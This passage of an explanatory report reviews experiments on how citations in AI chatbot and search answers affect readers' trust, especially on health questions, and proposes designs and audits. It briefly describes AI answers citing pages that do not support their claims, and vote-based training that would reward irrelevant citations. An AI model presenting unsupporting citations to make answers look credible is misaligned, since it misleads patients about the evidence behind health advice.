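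Applying these diagnostics to health assistants requires an altered copy of each page and, for some diagnostics, access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for Gemini or ChatGPT. If a model follows an altered page, that shows the page can change its answer, but not that the original page was the reason for the original answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method.

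A company could still run a simpler version on its own product. It could generate answers to a sample of health questions three times, once with the retrieved pages, once without them, and once with copies that reverse the key advice. If an answer stays the same all three times, the model probably wrote it from its training rather than from the pages it cites.

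## What do citations do to a reader's trust?

Citations usually make readers trust an AI answer slightly more, though most readers don't open them. Citations to accurate pages can also help readers reject a wrong answer. Most of the experiments used general questions, so it is less certain how far the results apply to health questions.

### No citations, one or five

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 online experiment with 303 people on how citations affect trust. Each person asked a chatbot about ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five, and the links in the cited answers were either "valid" or random.

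The software chose the "valid" links by putting the chatbot's finished answer into Google and attaching the top results. Nobody confirmed that those pages supported the answer. The random links came from other participants' questions. Citations appeared as small numbers, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number.

| Citations | Average trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
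| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

People trusted cited answers significantly more than uncited ones, but five citations did no significantly better than one. A second analysis separated valid from random links and adjusted for age, education and other personal characteristics:

change in trust = 0.394 if the answer has citations − 0.268 if they are random

A valid citation added about 0.39 points to trust ratings, and a random one about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust increased even when the citations were random, but they don't report a direct test of random citations against none. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a margin of error of at least 0.2 points for the 0.13 figure, so random citations may have had no effect.

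The closest reported comparison covers only the random-citation answers that people checked, which were a small minority. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). This doesn't show that checking cancelled a boost from the citations, because the people who checked may have been less trusting to begin with.

All these results are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

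### Why checking goes with lower trust

Participants checked citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. A "check" meant moving the mouse over a citation number, so the figure doesn't show how many people read a source. Among people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may come from accidental checks, since the mouse is more likely to pass over a citation number when there are five of them.

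People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust by revealing faults, such as a link to an irrelevant page, or people may have checked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which people who trust a mechanic don't watch the repair. Their data can't settle the question because people rated each answer only once. One result gives some support to the second explanation. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less, though they might have if they had noticed that the cited page was irrelevant. But the web address alone may not have shown them that.

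*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on checking, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions each, such as whether skin or lungs contain a higher percentage of water. An invented assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Half of its answers came with three links to real, relevant pages, and half came with an explanation.

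People clicked on a source in about 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. Those who clicked rated Theta's justification lower, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when its answer was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. People who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check its sources, which would explain why ratings were lower even for right answers. Checking probably also exposed faults, which would explain why the gap was larger for wrong ones.

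When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of people who clicked a link gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, since more careful people may be more likely to click. People who clicked also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. Nearly two-thirds of them still got the answer wrong, even though the linked pages were generally accurate.

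### Whether people notice bad links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, but the comparison is fair because the text of the answers was identical.

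The researchers also replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This made no significant difference to trust, even when they analyzed only the broken links, which anyone who clicked would have noticed. The other links in those answers were unchanged, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people miss one bad link than that they accept a whole list of them.

References had no significant effect on trust in the answers about vaccines and universal healthcare. The effect was also missing for gun control, immigration, taxes and climate change, so the health results may not mean that people are harder to sway on health. An effect this small is hard to detect when each question is tested separately.

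Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people's preferences when they used search assistants for their own purposes. Visitors to a website typed in a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 and fitted a standard model of such contests:

probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + b × A's lead in citations)

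As in BETR's formula, σ converts the total into a probability. The number b measures how strongly citations are associated with winning after accounting for the models' general strength, with 0 meaning no link. In a sample of about 800 conversations, b was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations. Longer answers have more room for citations and also won more votes, and voters may have liked something else about the answers with many links. But if a company trained its assistant on votes like these, the training would probably reward irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones. Voters also tended to prefer answers that cited social media and community platforms such as Substack, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Those preferences may be reasonable for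 a question about last night's match, but they would be a poor guide to choosing medical sources.

### An experiment with a drug dose

In a June 2025 experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount.

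Some people saw the answer alone. Others saw one of five "factuality indicators":

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus wording such as "not all the sources I checked agree"

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information to judge it, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression, all on a scale from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust and impression again.

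The indicators had very small effects on the first ratings. Source icons produced more trust than a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than no indicator. This may be partly because nobody could click on the icons in a screenshot. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Patients rarely learn this before they act, so the first ratings are more relevant to health questions.

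People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. Labeling an answer high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised its perceived accuracy by the same amount, about 0.15 points, even though the labels carried no information.

People were more sceptical of the medical answers, but this didn't seem to help them spot the wrong dose. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly by topic. Only the medical answers ended with advice to consult a professional, which may account for some of the scepticism.

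In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by the same team, only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers. The clicks in Kim's experiment suggest less checking, but they may not capture all of it, since the most common method people reported in the survey was looking things up elsewhere. People may also overstate how often they check.

### How to measure misplaced trust

Citations legitimise an answer if they raise readers' trust in it more than they raise its accuracy. To test for this, researchers need to know which answers are right and record separately how people treat right and wrong answers.

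Suppose an assistant answers 100 health questions and gets 80 right. A reader "accepts" an answer if they would act on it. The next table uses invented numbers to compare the same answers without citations, with citations that nobody opens, and with citations that readers check.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60 |
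| Citations, unopened | 64 of 80 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70 |
| Citations, checked | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 |

A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Three calculations show what the unopened citations did:

unearned rise in trust = change in answers accepted − change in right answers = (78 − 56) − (80 − 80) = 22

misplaced trust = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 14/20 = 70%, up from 40%

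discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 80% − 70% = 10 points, down from 20

Citations that readers never opened made them trust the answers more. They still made ten more good decisions than before, because most of the answers were right and readers had been too suspicious of them. When an assistant is usually right, almost anything that increases trust will increase the number of good decisions. But a simple count gives every decision the same weight, and accepting a dangerous dose may do far more harm than ignoring a sensible tip about diet. A study of health answers should therefore report misplaced trust separately, preferably weighted by how harmful each mistake would be.

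Li and Aral's result fits the definition of legitimising, since trust rose while the text stayed the same. But they didn't measure whether people trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did:

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
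| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Sources reduced misplaced trust by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. They also slightly increased agreement with right answers, so on this measure they did the opposite of legitimising. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. (People agreed with many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

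The effect on confidence is more worrying. When Theta was wrong, sources made participants more confident in their own final answers, even though most of those answers were still wrong. Some of the increase may come from people who used the links to find the right answer, but only 31.8% of participants shown sources without an explanation did so.

The benefit also depended on links that supported the answer. In Google's AI Overviews, linked pages support only about half of the health statements they accompany, so readers who click would less often find the evidence to catch a mistake. None of these experiments showed people the same health answer citing first a clinical guideline and then a wellness blog. That comparison would show whether readers' trust depends on the quality of a source or only on its presence.

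### Designs that could help readers

An assistant could quote the passage that supports each claim so that readers don't have to search a long page for it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, and participants liked this idea because it made checking less work. The team also cites earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was built into the answer, for example in a drop-down panel. But a quotation can lose its context, as a search snippet can, so it should include the group of patients the advice is for.

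A label such as "clinical guideline" or "patient's account" would let readers identify the type of source without clicking. But labels can strongly influence people, so wrong ones are dangerous. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information from professionals or a language model, and labelled it as human or AI, sometimes falsely. People trusted information labelled as human more, regardless of its actual source. If a supplement shop got itself labelled as a medical organisation, readers might trust it more than if it had no label.

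The assistant could also say when sources conflict or the evidence is weak. Li and Aral tested something similar by marking statements with conflicting evidence online in orange. Some answers had only orange marks, while others also had green marks on well-supported statements. On average, the marks lowered trust by 0.16 points. Most of the drop probably came from the answers with only orange marks, which people trusted 0.34 points less than those with both colours. Lower trust isn't a failure if the evidence conflicts, though a company that wants people to like its product may see it as one.

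Such warnings help only if they appear on answers that warrant them. In Warren's experiment, low-confidence indicators lowered perceived accuracy about as much for correct answers as for incorrect ones. The interviewees also disagreed about what confidence meant: some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the source. Specific wording, such as "two guidelines disagree about this dose", would be less ambiguous.

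Contradictions inside an answer can also make readers doubt it. In Kim's experiment, people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference could partly reflect differences between the questions. The result still suggests that an assistant shouldn't hide a conflict between its sources to make the answer read better.

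An assistant could combine these designs. For a claim about enzyme capsules, it could show the sentence from the guideline, the name of the health body, the date and the panel's rating of the evidence. A reader could take that in within a few seconds, which is more realistic than expecting them to open three pages. But researchers would need to test the combination on both right and wrong health answers, because the detail could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

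### Checking on behalf of other readers

Citations can be useful even if most readers ignore them, because doctors, journalists, charities and auditors can follow the links, find patterns of error and press the company to fix them. Agnoli and colleagues used the links to measure how often cited pages supported AI Overviews, and links helped the British Liver Trust see that an answer about blood tests relied on foreign sources. Without links, outsiders could still have judged whether the answers were right, but not whether the cited evidence supported them.

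This is a strong reason to keep citations, but not a reason to trust a particular answer because it has them. Outside auditors can only publish what they find and hope the company responds. They also see a small sample of answers, and an assistant may give the next patient a different answer with different links. Even when auditors find a serious problem, a correction can take months, as it did with the liver test answers.
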